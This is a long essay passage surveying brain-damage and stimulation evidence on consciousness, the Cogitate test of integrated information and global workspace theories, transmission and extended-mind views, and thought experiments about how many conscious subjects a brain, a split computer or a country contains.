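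Damage to the cortex often removes one kind of experience and leaves the rest. People with injuries on the underside of the visual cortex may see the world in shades of grey, although their eyes work normally. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who had lost the ability to see movement after damage to both sides of the brain. When she poured tea, the stream looked frozen, and she could not see the level rising in the cup. Large frontal injuries have a different effect. In the 1930s the neurologist Richard Brickner described a man who could still hold ordinary conversations after a surgeon had removed much of both frontal lobes. Some neuroscientists conclude that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, is not necessary for consciousness. Others reply that surgeons have rarely removed all of it on both sides, so the remaining tissue may have been enough to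 support consciousness.

### Stimulation

If damage to the thalamus can end consciousness, stimulating the thalamus might restore it. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh, Yuri Saalmann and colleagues kept macaques under steady anaesthesia and passed current through the central lateral nucleus, a small part of the thalamus. When the current pulsed 50 times a second, the animals opened their eyes and moved much as they would when awake, and activity in their cortex became more like that of waking animals. When the current stopped, they became unresponsive again. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported that similar stimulation helped a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. He began to name objects and to eat by mouth.

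Masi objects that such findings do not show that consciousness is located in the thalamus. Shutting down the thalamus also stops visual signals from the eyes reaching the cortex, but nobody concludes that seeing takes place in the thalamus. He also doubts that anaesthetised subjects always lack experience. People under light "twilight" sedation can respond to instructions during an operation and remember nothing afterwards, so failing to remember an experience does not show that there was none. His doubt applies particularly to macaques, which cannot report anything even after they wake. But his objection about the thalamus shows only that it may be a switch or a relay, and experiences could still occur in the cortex it controls.

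Surgeons treating epilepsy sometimes stimulate the cortex of awake patients to identify tissue they should not remove, and the patients can say what they experience. Stimulating the visual cortex, at the back of the head, makes them see flashes whose position depends on the point stimulated. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a part of one patient's fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responds strongly to faces. The patient said that the doctor's face had changed into somebody else's, while other things in the room looked much the same. So changing activity in one small area can change one part of an experience, as an identity theorist would expect.

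The effects also vary by brain region. In 2020, Kieran Fox and colleagues reported on more than 1,500 stimulated sites in 67 patients. Stimulation changed experience most often in sensory and motor areas, and much less often in areas that combine information from several sources, including much of the prefrontal cortex. This could mean that prefrontal activity contributes little to experience, or it could reflect how stimulation works. Current spreads through tens of thousands of neurons at once. In sensory areas, where neighbouring neurons have similar functions, this can produce something the patient notices, but in the prefrontal cortex, where neurons with different functions are mixed together, it may produce only noise.

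The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of hundreds of patients. When he made a patient's hand move, the patient would typically say that Penfield had moved it. He never found a point where current made a patient believe something or decide to do something, and late in life he came to the dualist conclusion that the mind was probably separate from the brain. The inference is weak, since believing and deciding might depend on patterns of activity too complicated for an electrode to produce.

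### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

Stimulation can also help to show whether someone is conscious when they can't respond. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complicated the cortex's response to a disturbance is. It works as follows:

1. A coil held against the head gives a brief magnetic pulse, which produces an electric current in a patch of cortex underneath.
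2. Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram, or EEG, for about a third of a second afterwards. The researchers average the responses to many pulses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the recorded signals. It makes a grid with a row for each part and a column for each moment, and enters 1 where activity differs significantly from its level before the pulse, and 0 elsewhere.
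4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns are needed to rebuild the grid. The researchers then adjust the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

The adjusted value is c × log₂L ÷ (L × H), where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries, and H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p the proportion of 1s. H is greatest when half the entries are 1s, so dividing by it prevents a grid from scoring highly merely because its 1s and 0s are evenly mixed. A random grid scores about 1, and a grid in which a few patterns keep recurring scores close to 0.

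The score is low if the response stays near the coil, because most rows are then empty. It is also low if the response spreads but is the same in every area, because one row then describes the rest. The score is high only if many areas respond in different ways. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, the response is usually local or uniform. In waking people, it spreads and keeps changing for a few hundred milliseconds.

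In a 2016 study, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues looked for a cut-off by testing 102 healthy people and 48 patients with brain injuries who could communicate. Their conscious conditions included dreaming sleep and anaesthesia with ketamine, in which people do not respond but afterwards describe vivid dreams. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error, so the index does not simply measure whether someone can respond. The researchers then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and 36 (94.7 per cent) scored above the cut-off. So did nine of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative.

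Those nine may be conscious without being able to show it, but there is no independent way to check. The calibration also depends on memory, since people were classed as unconscious if they reported no experience on waking. If some of them had experiences and forgot them, as Masi suspects, the cut-off separates states people remember from states they don't. It would still be useful to doctors, but it would not show whether someone was having an experience.

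The index came from work on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how far a system acts on itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call the results encouraging but not a strong test of the theory's distinctive claims. They think the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well and arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, because a brain that broadcasts information widely should also respond in a widespread and varied way. The index gives one number for the whole cortex, so it cannot identify which part is conscious, and researchers who interpret that number as a person's level of consciousness assume that each head contains one subject.

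### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers have proposed more than 20 theories of consciousness, and most experiments have supported the theory that the experimenters already favoured. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Itay Yaron and Liad Mudrik surveyed more than 400 experiments and could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. In 2018 supporters of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory met in Seattle to plan one, which became known as Cogitate. Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts led it, and scientists committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

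Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and shows location well, on 120 of them. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects magnetic fields outside the head and follows changes in milliseconds, on another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes inside their skulls. For the two non-surgical methods, the team refined its analyses on a third of the usable data and tested the theories' predictions on the rest.

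Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each facing left, right or forwards, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two particular items. In some blocks these were a face and an object, so letters and letter-like shapes did not matter to the task, and in other blocks this was reversed. The pictures were large and clear, and a surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people noticed even those that did not matter to the task. By comparing pictures that mattered with pictures that did not, researchers could separate brain activity that accompanies seeing from activity that accompanies preparing to press a button.

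The rivals made different predictions about where in the brain researchers would find information about the picture, how long the activity would last and which areas would work together:

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mostly in the back of the cortex; recordings from the prefrontal cortex would add nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well as the back |
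| Duration | Activity at the back for as long as the picture was visible | Brief prefrontal bursts, called ignition, when the picture appeared and when it disappeared |
| Connections | Synchrony among areas at the back, for as long as the picture was visible | Brief synchrony between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex |

A theory passed a test if its prediction held for at least one feature of the pictures or, in the test of location, for one category and one orientation. Because this standard was lenient, the failures are stronger evidence against the theories.

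A computer program could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes implanted at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture was shown. Using prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70 per cent accurate, for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Both results held when the program learned from pictures that mattered to the task and was tested on pictures that didn't, or the reverse. The program could also identify the direction a face was pointing using the electrodes at the back, but not the prefrontal ones. Using magnetoencephalography of the prefrontal cortex, it identified the direction with 35 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and the difference may have come from signals leaking in from the back. Adding prefrontal data to those from the back never improved accuracy in the two methods that can follow rapid changes.

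Of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Only eight of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces did so, but this was enough for integrated information theory to pass the test on duration. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted bursts at both the beginning and the end. The method could detect this pattern, because it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. An exploratory analysis found two bursts at one prefrontal electrode, but they came earlier than predicted. Integrated information theory also had a difficulty, because information about which way a face was pointing disappeared from the back of the brain after half a second, although the face was still on the screen.

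Neither prediction about connections held on the measure the rivals had agreed on. Visual areas synchronised only early, briefly and at low frequencies. A second measure, based on changes in signal strength, showed brief connections between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, as supporters of the workspace theory had predicted. But the researchers chose this measure after the agreed one had supported neither prediction, so the result is weaker evidence.

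Ferrante and colleagues described the results as "substantially challenging key tenets of both theories". They considered the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct problem for integrated information theory. The most direct problem for the workspace theory was the missing burst when a picture disappeared, because seeing the screen go blank is a new experience, which should enter the workspace. They did not declare a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

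Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, replying for integrated information theory, claimed that the results supported their view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony mainly to sampling, because only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also pointed out that the team had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The objection about sampling is reasonable, although magnetoencephalography, which covers the whole head, did not find the synchrony either.

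Stanislas Dehaene, the workspace theory's main architect, stressed that the prefrontal cortex had responded to pictures that were irrelevant to the task. He suggested that participants became conscious of each picture briefly and then thought about something else, so they might not have been conscious of its disappearance. He argued that activity at the back of the brain doesn't settle the matter, because visual neurons also respond to pictures under general anaesthesia. Prefrontal neurons with different functions are intermingled, which makes their signals hard to decode with electrodes that each cover tens of thousands of cells.

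Dehaene's suggestion about wandering thoughts is plausible, and the memory test does not exclude it, because people can remember a picture that they stopped attending to after half a second. But the suggestion makes the theory harder to test, since almost any missing signal could be attributed to the participant thinking of something else. Boly, Koch and Tononi's claim about sufficiency goes beyond the data, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and the experiment could not show what the back of the brain would do without one. They predict that people would still see faces if the prefrontal cortex were inactive, which could be tested directly.

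When the results were presented in 2023, Block noted that evidence for the back of the brain doesn't specifically support integrated information theory, because several other theories also locate visual experience there. Quanta Magazine also quotes the psychologist Olivia Carter, who thinks one theory is about what experience is like and the other mostly about attention and working memory. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the experiment could test only how each theory might work in a brain, not its core claims. At the 2023 presentation, Koch conceded his 1998 bet with Chalmers that scientists would identify the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years.

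None of the three predictions concerned how many subjects a brain contains. The experimenters assumed that each participant was one subject and tested which tissue was involved. Boly, Koch and Tononi said that a prefrontal area would belong to the conscious part of the brain if its connections were dense and grid-like, as they are at the back. On their view, the conscious part could have an irregular edge that follows the wiring rather than the anatomical division between front and back.

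### Work since Cogitate

Cogitate concentrated on the cortex. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from both the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex of five people who had electrodes in the thalamus to treat chronic headaches. The patients looked for a pattern so faint that they saw it only some of the time, and moved their eyes to report whether they had seen it. Two groups of cells in the thalamus, the intralaminar and medial nuclei, responded differently to seen and unseen patterns, and did so earlier and more strongly than the prefrontal cortex. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception. However, the study had only five patients, and all of them had to report what they saw, so some of the activity may have reflected the decision to report.

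Asking people to report what they saw had already distorted the evidence for the workspace theory. For years its supporters treated a brain wave called the P3b, which typically peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appears, as a sign of conscious perception. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 meeting, researchers compared trials in which people reported what they saw with trials in which they did not. They used a classifier trained on brain signals to label the trials that had no reports. Both kinds of trial produced an early signal at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and a group of signals at about 320 to 550 milliseconds. The P3b occurred only in trials with reports, after the prompt to answer. Dehaene had already moved the start of ignition to about 200 milliseconds in his reply to the Cogitate results.

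According to the critique *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Cogitate was still the only collaboration funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation to have published results by September 2025. The critique seems right to conclude that such collaborations cannot eliminate most theories. There are more than two dozen, and each collaboration compares only a few, costs millions and takes years, during which the theorists can revise their views. Collaborations can still force theorists to commit to predictions, such as what should happen at the end of an experience, which supporters of the workspace theory had not previously specified.

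Other tests are in progress. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice, whose brains researchers can record in far more detail than human brains. Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input. One of its experiments, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, concerns the part of the visual field where each eye has no light receptors. According to integrated information theory, differences in the connections between neurons should distort the space a person experiences, even when those neurons are inactive. If so, the physical arrangement that makes up an experience would include inactive neurons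 and their wiring, which are left out when a neural correlate is defined, as it usually is, as the smallest sufficient activity.

### Whether the brain produces or transmits consciousness

The evidence so far shows that human experience depends on the brain, which the transmission view also allows. James set out that view in *Human Immortality* (1898), a lecture on whether the mind could survive death. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but added release as a third kind of function, alongside production and transmission. A crossbow's trigger, for example, releases the string, which then moves because of the tension in the bow. Besides the prism, his examples of transmission included the keys of an organ, which let air into some pipes and not others but do not make the air.

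James also thought the idea that matter produces consciousness was "not a jot more simple or credible in itself" than the idea that matter transmits it. In the 1950s the novelist Aldous Huxley described the brain as a "reducing valve" that limits a universal Mind at Large to what an animal needs for survival. Masi, who defends this family of views, compares the brain to computer hardware, which does nothing useful without software written by someone outside it.

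The computer is a poor example for his purpose. A running program is a pattern of electrical states in the machine, and damaging the right part of the memory destroys it. Nothing has to reach the machine from outside while the program runs. If the comparison supports anything, it supports functionalism.

The best-known reply to the transmission theory is that specific damage removes specific contents. If the brain only transmitted consciousness, we might expect damage to make experience dimmer or narrower overall. Instead, a person can lose only the ability to see movement, or only the ability to recognise faces. A transmission theorist can answer that each part of the brain transmits one kind of content. This is consistent, but it requires a separate channel for every specialised area neuroscientists find, and the theory offers no reason to expect these channels other than the effects of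 damage.

Some injuries are harder to reconcile with the theory because they also change a person's judgement about what is missing. In Anton's syndrome, people who have gone blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Someone looking through a dirty window knows that the window is dirty, so an intact mind using a damaged brain might be expected to notice the damage, even if it could not report it. The theorist may reply that noticing also depends on transmission, and that what lies beyond the brain does not notice, remember or judge anything. But the more of the mind the theorist attributes to the brain, the less is left to be transmitted. Eventually only consciousness without contents would remain, which could hardly be the personal mind whose survival James wanted to defend.

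Lesion and stimulation experiments cannot distinguish production theories from transmission theories if transmission theorists can choose the channels after seeing the results. Other observations might distinguish them. Awareness that continued while the brain was inactive would count heavily against production, provided that researchers could establish when the awareness occurred. Neurons that fired without a sufficient physical cause would also count heavily against it, if the transmission theory held that a mind outside the brain acts on them.

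Huxley's version is easier to test. If the brain acts as a valve that limits experience, experience should sometimes become richer as brain activity falls. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, reduced blood flow in parts of the brain, including the thalamus, and defenders of the filter idea cited this as support. But a drug can make activity less orderly by weakening the areas that normally restrain others. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that brain signals under psilocybin, LSD and ketamine were more varied than in normal waking, using a measure of compressibility like the one in the perturbational complexity index. The richer experience went with more varied brain activity, as most brain-based theorists would expect. Evidence for Huxley's version would have to show experience becoming richer while brain activity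 became both weaker and simpler.

Masi accepts that a physicalist could explain each finding separately, and claims only that together they fit a view on which mind is fundamental "equally well". If so, the findings do not favour his view, and the choice between the two views depends on other considerations, such as simplicity or the explanatory gap.

The transmission theory also doesn't settle how many minds there are. If a single consciousness lies behind all brains, each brain makes a separate mind by restricting it. Critics objected to James that individuals would then merge at death. He replied in the preface to the second edition that the consciousness behind the brain could be as individual as anyone liked, with a separate mind behind each brain. Brains explain why there are many minds only in the version with a single consciousness. The effects of brain damage fit both versions, so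 James's theory needs a further principle to say where one mind ends and another begins.

### Experience beyond the skull

Some philosophers hold that experience extends beyond the skull, without supposing that it has an outside source. Susan Hurley, in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), and Alva Noë, in *Action in Perception* (2004), argued that a whole animal perceives by exploring its surroundings. Seeing a vase involves knowing how its appearance will change as you move your eyes or walk around it. On the stronger version of the view, the physical basis of the experience includes the moving body and the vase as well as the brain.

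Hurley and Noë's favourite evidence comes from devices that replace one sense with another. In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a video camera to a grid of small vibrating points pressed against a blind person's back. At first users felt only tickling. After practice in moving the camera themselves, they began to perceive objects in front of them, but people who did not control the camera continued to feel patterns on their backs. The signals reached the brain through touch in both cases, so Hurley and Noë explained the difference by how the signals changed when the user moved.

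This shows that movement shapes experience, but not that the movement or the vase is part of the experience. Practice changes the brain, and the changed brain could be sufficient for the experience. Block has emphasized this distinction between what causes an experience and what constitutes it.

Dreaming is the most direct evidence for Block's side. During dreaming sleep, most muscles are paralysed and little information arrives from the senses, yet people experience seeing faces and walking through houses. Waking people can also have experiences without moving. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a drug derived from curare, a plant poison, while they pumped air into his lungs. He reported that he had been fully aware throughout and could describe what had happened in the room.

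Noë can reply that Smith still knew how things would look if he moved, and that perception requires only this knowledge. But Smith's knowledge must have been stored in him while he lay still, most likely in his brain, which removes the reason to include movement in the physical basis. Noë also observed that dreams are less stable than waking experience. A line of writing may change when the dreamer looks at it again, and Noë attributes this to the absence of a world to keep it stable. That may be true, but it implies that the world is necessary only for stable and detailed experience, and that a less stable kind can occur inside the head.

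Andy Clark, known for arguing that notebooks and phones can be part of a person's mind, claimed in 2009 that beliefs could extend into the world but that consciousness probably does not. His reason was that conscious experience seems to need fast, detailed exchanges among many brain areas at once, and signals that pass through muscles into the world are too slow and coarse. If he is right, signal speed could help explain why a conscious subject does not extend beyond the skull. It would not by itself explain why the cerebellum, which also signals quickly, makes no obvious contribution to consciousness.

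One of the INTREPID experiments, described in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), is designed to test how much action matters to experience. It uses an illusion in which a stationary dot vanishes from experience when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants look towards the place where the dot vanished. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to reproduce the same visual input. If the dot reappears sooner when they move their eyes, action makes a difference even with the same input. Active inference, the theory behind the test, counts shifts of attention as actions, so it does not require muscles to move or experience to extend outside the head. A positive result would support Noë's emphasis on exploring but not his claim about the vase.

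The stronger claim also makes it harder to say where one mind ends. If two people look at the same vase, the vase would be part of the physical basis of both their experiences, so their minds would overlap there without either person sharing the other's point of view. Hurley and Noë could reply that the subject is the animal that explores, and that each animal explores with its own body. But then the boundary between subjects depends on the body, and including the vase doesn't help to draw it.

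## Thought experiments about how many minds a brain contains

If the whole physical basis of experience is inside the skull, it does not include the shared vase, but that does not settle how many minds the skull contains. Most people with a brain-based view assume there is only one. Philosophers have invented cases to test that assumption, and the simplest needs only an ordinary brain and some arithmetic.

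### The brain minus one neuron

Peter Unger's *The Mental Problems of the Many* begins with clouds. A cloud consists of water droplets that thin out gradually, though from the ground its edge may look clean. Two collections of these droplets might differ only in that one includes a certain droplet on the far left and the other instead includes one on the far right. Because they are otherwise the same, if either is a cloud, both are. There are many such pairs of droplets, and choosing one from each pair in every possible way gives millions of clouds where we see one.

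A brain is also a collection of small parts with no precise boundary. With 86 billion neurons, it contains 86 billion collections that leave out one neuron, and about 3.7 × 10²¹ that leave out two. Losing a neuron does not end anyone's consciousness, so each collection seems sufficient for consciousness. Leaving out much more may not matter either. An ordinary brain minus its cerebellum is much like the whole brain of the woman who grew up without one, and she was conscious.

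Unger can accept that billions of overlapping bodies are digesting his chocolate, because that is little more than a choice of words, but he finds it incredible that billions of conscious subjects are tasting it.

Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, argues that physicalists have trouble denying that a brain contains many conscious minds. In the thought experiment, a brain in a vat is an exact copy of yours minus one neuron, and a computer supplies the signals that keep it in the same state. If physicalism is true, that brain is presumably conscious, since nothing else in the vat could be. Your own brain minus that neuron is internally identical to it. So if consciousness depends only on a thing's internal properties, this part of your brain is conscious too, and so are billions of other parts.

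Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, denies that consciousness depends only on what a thing is like in itself. A house minus one window would be a house if the window had never existed, but while the window is there, the rest is only part of a house. Sider calls properties like being a house maximal, meaning roughly that large parts of a thing with the property do not have it themselves. If consciousness is maximal, your brain minus a neuron would be conscious on its own but is not conscious while it is part of you.

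Sider still has to say that the part has everything internal that a conscious thing has, and he calls such a part conscious*. Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, replies that this renames the billions of subjects without removing any. Being merely conscious* feels the same as being conscious, so nobody could tell by introspection which they were. Cutter argues that a part of you that is internally just like someone in agony is no better off for having one more neuron next to it. Nothing comparable is at stake with a table and the same table minus a corner, because nothing is good or bad for a table. This seems decisive against using maximality to reduce the number of sufferers, because a rule about when to use the word "conscious" cannot settle how many things are in pain in the way that a rule about the word "house" can settle how many houses there are.

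Counting by overlap works better. David Lewis suggested in 1993 that we usually count ordinary things as one when they are almost identical. Your brain minus one neuron and your brain minus a different neuron differ only in those two neurons, so by this method they are one subject. *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* makes a related proposal about a person and their brain, which it treats as two subjects sharing one stream of consciousness. Counting both would count that stream twice, which explains why we are reluctant to speak of two minds.

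Cutter objects that the many subjects would still matter morally. Larger people contain vastly more of these overlapping subjects than smaller people, so if we ought to relieve the pain of as many subjects as possible, we should treat large patients first. But that principle is plausible only for separate sufferers, and someone who counts near-identical subjects as one can do the same when deciding whom to help. This reply makes "one mind" a rough count, like "one cloud", and it works only when the subjects overlap almost completely.

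Unger leans towards dualism and suggests that all the overlapping brains jointly produce a single non-physical mind, because nature limits them to one. Bynoe and Jones (2013), in *Solitude without Souls*, answer that this solution depends only on its structure, and that people who reject souls can adopt it. They seem right, but in both versions the limit of one mind restates what we wanted to explain.

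### One circuit becoming two

The brains in Unger's case share almost all their neurons. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains that are exactly alike but share none. He argues that they have two experiences, even if the experiences feel the same. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, so on that view nobody could ever create new pain by hurting someone.

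The philosopher Arnold Zuboff disagreed. He held, much as Schrödinger did, that there is only one person in all conscious life. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps their parts one at a time until all their matter has changed places. You do not seem to move at any step, yet you end up at the other end, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about which person is where.

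If copying a brain creates a second experience, there should be a point in the copying at which it appears. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, although he thinks the argument could be restated for brains in vats. He divides each of the computer's wires lengthwise:

1. A single copper wire carries a signal.
2. We imagine a plane running along the wire, dividing it into an upper and a lower half. No current happens to cross the plane.
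3. An engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Splitting every memory cell and logic gate in the same way turns one computer into two, each running the whole program. Bostrom argues that imagining a plane cannot create a mind, and neither can moving apart two things that already work independently, so the second experience must appear at the third stage, when the insulation is added. The insulation stops no actual current, since none was crossing, but it changes what would have happened if something had blocked the upper half of a wire. Without the insulation, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half.

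The third stage can be gradual, with the engineer insulating one component at a time. Duplicating a single logic gate duplicates no experience, because a gate is too simple to support any. Once a large enough section has had its own insulated copy for long enough, any experience that section would support alone exists twice. Perhaps a mind's auditory experience could be duplicated while its visual experience is not.

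Alternatively, the engineer puts a leaky insulator everywhere, which lets each signal through with probability P. When P is 1 there is one computer, and when P is 0 there are two. For values in between, nobody can say that some fragments of the experience have split and others have not, because the insulator is the same throughout. Any exact value of P at which a second mind suddenly appeared would be arbitrary. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences can be a fraction. He reaches the same conclusion about a single computer with unreliable parts that completes the program correctly by luck, which might produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain whose quantity fell from 1 to 0.3 would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do.

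This matters for the thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons with silicon. If the quantity of experience fell but its character stayed the same, the patient would have no change to notice. The patient's failure to notice a change would therefore not show that experience had survived.

It is hard to make sense of 0.85 of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reply that our inability to imagine being 7/8 of a subject is no evidence against such subjects, just as our inability to imagine a bat's echolocation does not show that bats have no such experiences. This removes an objection but gives no reason to believe in fractional subjects. One could say instead that there is no fact about whether the half-divided computer has one mind or two. Bostrom allows this, and treats fractions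 as a more precise way to describe such cases.

The third stage is more doubtful. Campero and colleagues list the objection to computational theories that computation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, whereas consciousness apparently does not. An identity theorist who takes an experience to be the activity that actually occurs can deny that an idle sheet of insulation creates a subject. But the same activity occurs at all four stages, so either distance creates the second mind, which is odd, or there were two from the start. If there were two, there were also three or a thousand, since we could have imagined cutting the wire into any number of slices.

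### The United States as a subject

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that if materialism is true, there is probably a mind above the level of the brain: the country as a whole has experiences in addition to those of its people. His argument uses two invented species. Supersquids are as intelligent as humans, but their brains are spread among a thousand tentacles, which still communicate by light signals when detached. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, make good conversation and appreciate Shakespeare, but they have ten million insects in place of neurons, and no single insect knows who Shakespeare was.

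Materialists usually think that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised. Schwitzgebel argues that they therefore have no good reason to deny consciousness to either species, and so cannot deny that something is conscious merely because there are gaps between its parts or because its parts are animals.

He then compares the number of connections in a brain with the number between people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation these receptors receive comes from what other people do, there are also about 10¹⁴ connections between people. The country pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it behaves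 at least as intelligently as a small mammal, and most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious.

The comparison of numbers is generous, because most of the light that reaches people's eyes makes no difference to what they do. Schwitzgebel says the same is true of most signals between neurons, and accepts that quantity alone is not enough. His argument relies more on the general features he lists, such as flexible pursuit of goals and self-monitoring. Materialists who rely on those features must either accept his conclusion or say what else a conscious subject needs.

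The quickest way to avoid finding many minds in one brain is an anti-nesting rule, which forbids one conscious thing to be part of another. Putnam adopted such a rule in the 1960s so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain, but he gave no independent argument for it. Block objected with a case in which tiny conscious creatures move into your brain, each doing the work of one neuron. You would talk and act as before, yet by Putnam's rule you would have lost consciousness. Integrated information theory has a different rule, that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that a large enough election could then make every voter unconscious, and that a single extra postal vote could cause the change without altering how anyone behaved. Both rules are arbitrary because they imply that a thing can lose consciousness through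 a change in its parts, or in something it belongs to, while everything it does stays the same.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a narrower and more promising rule, which depends on how a group's members represent the group. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this rule also seems ad hoc, may not exclude actual groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

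Chalmers suggested the other proposal to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. Suppose two intelligent pilots sit inside an anthead's hump and steer it by talking to each other. Nearly all the intelligence is theirs, so there seems to be no need for a third mind. The United States may be more like this anthead than like the one full of insects, since its cleverest decisions come from clever people. This is probably the materialist's best reply, because it concerns how the whole works and not just whether its parts are conscious. But it makes the answer a matter of degree, and nobody has measured how much of a country's intelligence comes from the relations between its citizens.

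### Dividing and joining a brain

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Most of the discussion has concerned which of the two resulting people, if either, would be Parfit. After the operation there would clearly be two minds, since the two people would have separate experiences, but it is harder to say how many there were before. If each half can support a mind alone, then by Cutter's reasoning each was already conscious while they were joined, so one head contained three subjects: the left half, the right half and the whole. Their overlap does not justify counting them as one, because the halves share no parts with each other and each is only half of the whole.

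Parfit gave a better reply, which was to count streams of experience rather than pieces of tissue. He imagined being able to disconnect the halves of his brain by raising an eyebrow. Short of time in a physics exam, he disconnects them, tries two methods of solving a problem at once, one with each hand, and then reconnects them to copy out the better answer. While they are disconnected, neither stream includes the other's calculation, and afterwards he remembers doing both. On this account there is one stream, then two, then one. While the halves are joined, they share a single stream, so neither has one of its own.

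Unger asks of a similar case where the original subject is while there are two. It seems absurd that she is just one of them, and unsatisfactory that she stops existing and then returns. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, denies that there is any simple substance, such as a soul, whose location we would have to settle. On his view, a person's existence consists in a body and a series of related mental events. Once we know which experiences occur together, there is nothing more to find out about the subject.

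This answers Unger, but only if experiences either occur together or do not. Suppose the surgeon cuts the fibres between the halves one at a time. Cutting any single fibre seems too small a change to turn one stream into two. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe this difficulty for any theory that separates minds by "moats" of weak connection, since there are also weaker connections within a brain, and any threshold for which of them mark a boundary seems arbitrary. At an intermediate stage, a mood might occur together with each calculation although the calculations did not occur together, so there would be neither one stream nor two.

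The same question arises when brains are joined. If engineers connected two people's brains fibre by fibre, Parfit's method would at some point give one stream of consciousness instead of two. Luke Roelofs argues, however, that the experiences of two different subjects could be unified. If so, unifying the experiences would not by itself merge the people. Roelofs also thinks that ordinary perception gives us some idea of what such unity would be like. Surgeons have divided actual brains, and a few twins are born with joined ones, so observation can help with part of this dispute.

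Each case raises different boundary problems from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's list. Unger's raises the lower-levels problem, which is whether there are subjects inside a person, and the hard boundary problem, since no particular neuron marks the edge. Bostrom's concerns the private boundary between neighbours of the same size, and his fractions challenge the assumption that this boundary must be sharp. Schwitzgebel's raises the higher-levels problem, applied to a country instead of a choir. Parfit's division raises the lower-levels problem again, but his exam also raises the temporal problem, because a subject has to last through a period when there are two streams. Joining two brains would test the private boundary directly.

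## Patients whose brains are divided or joined

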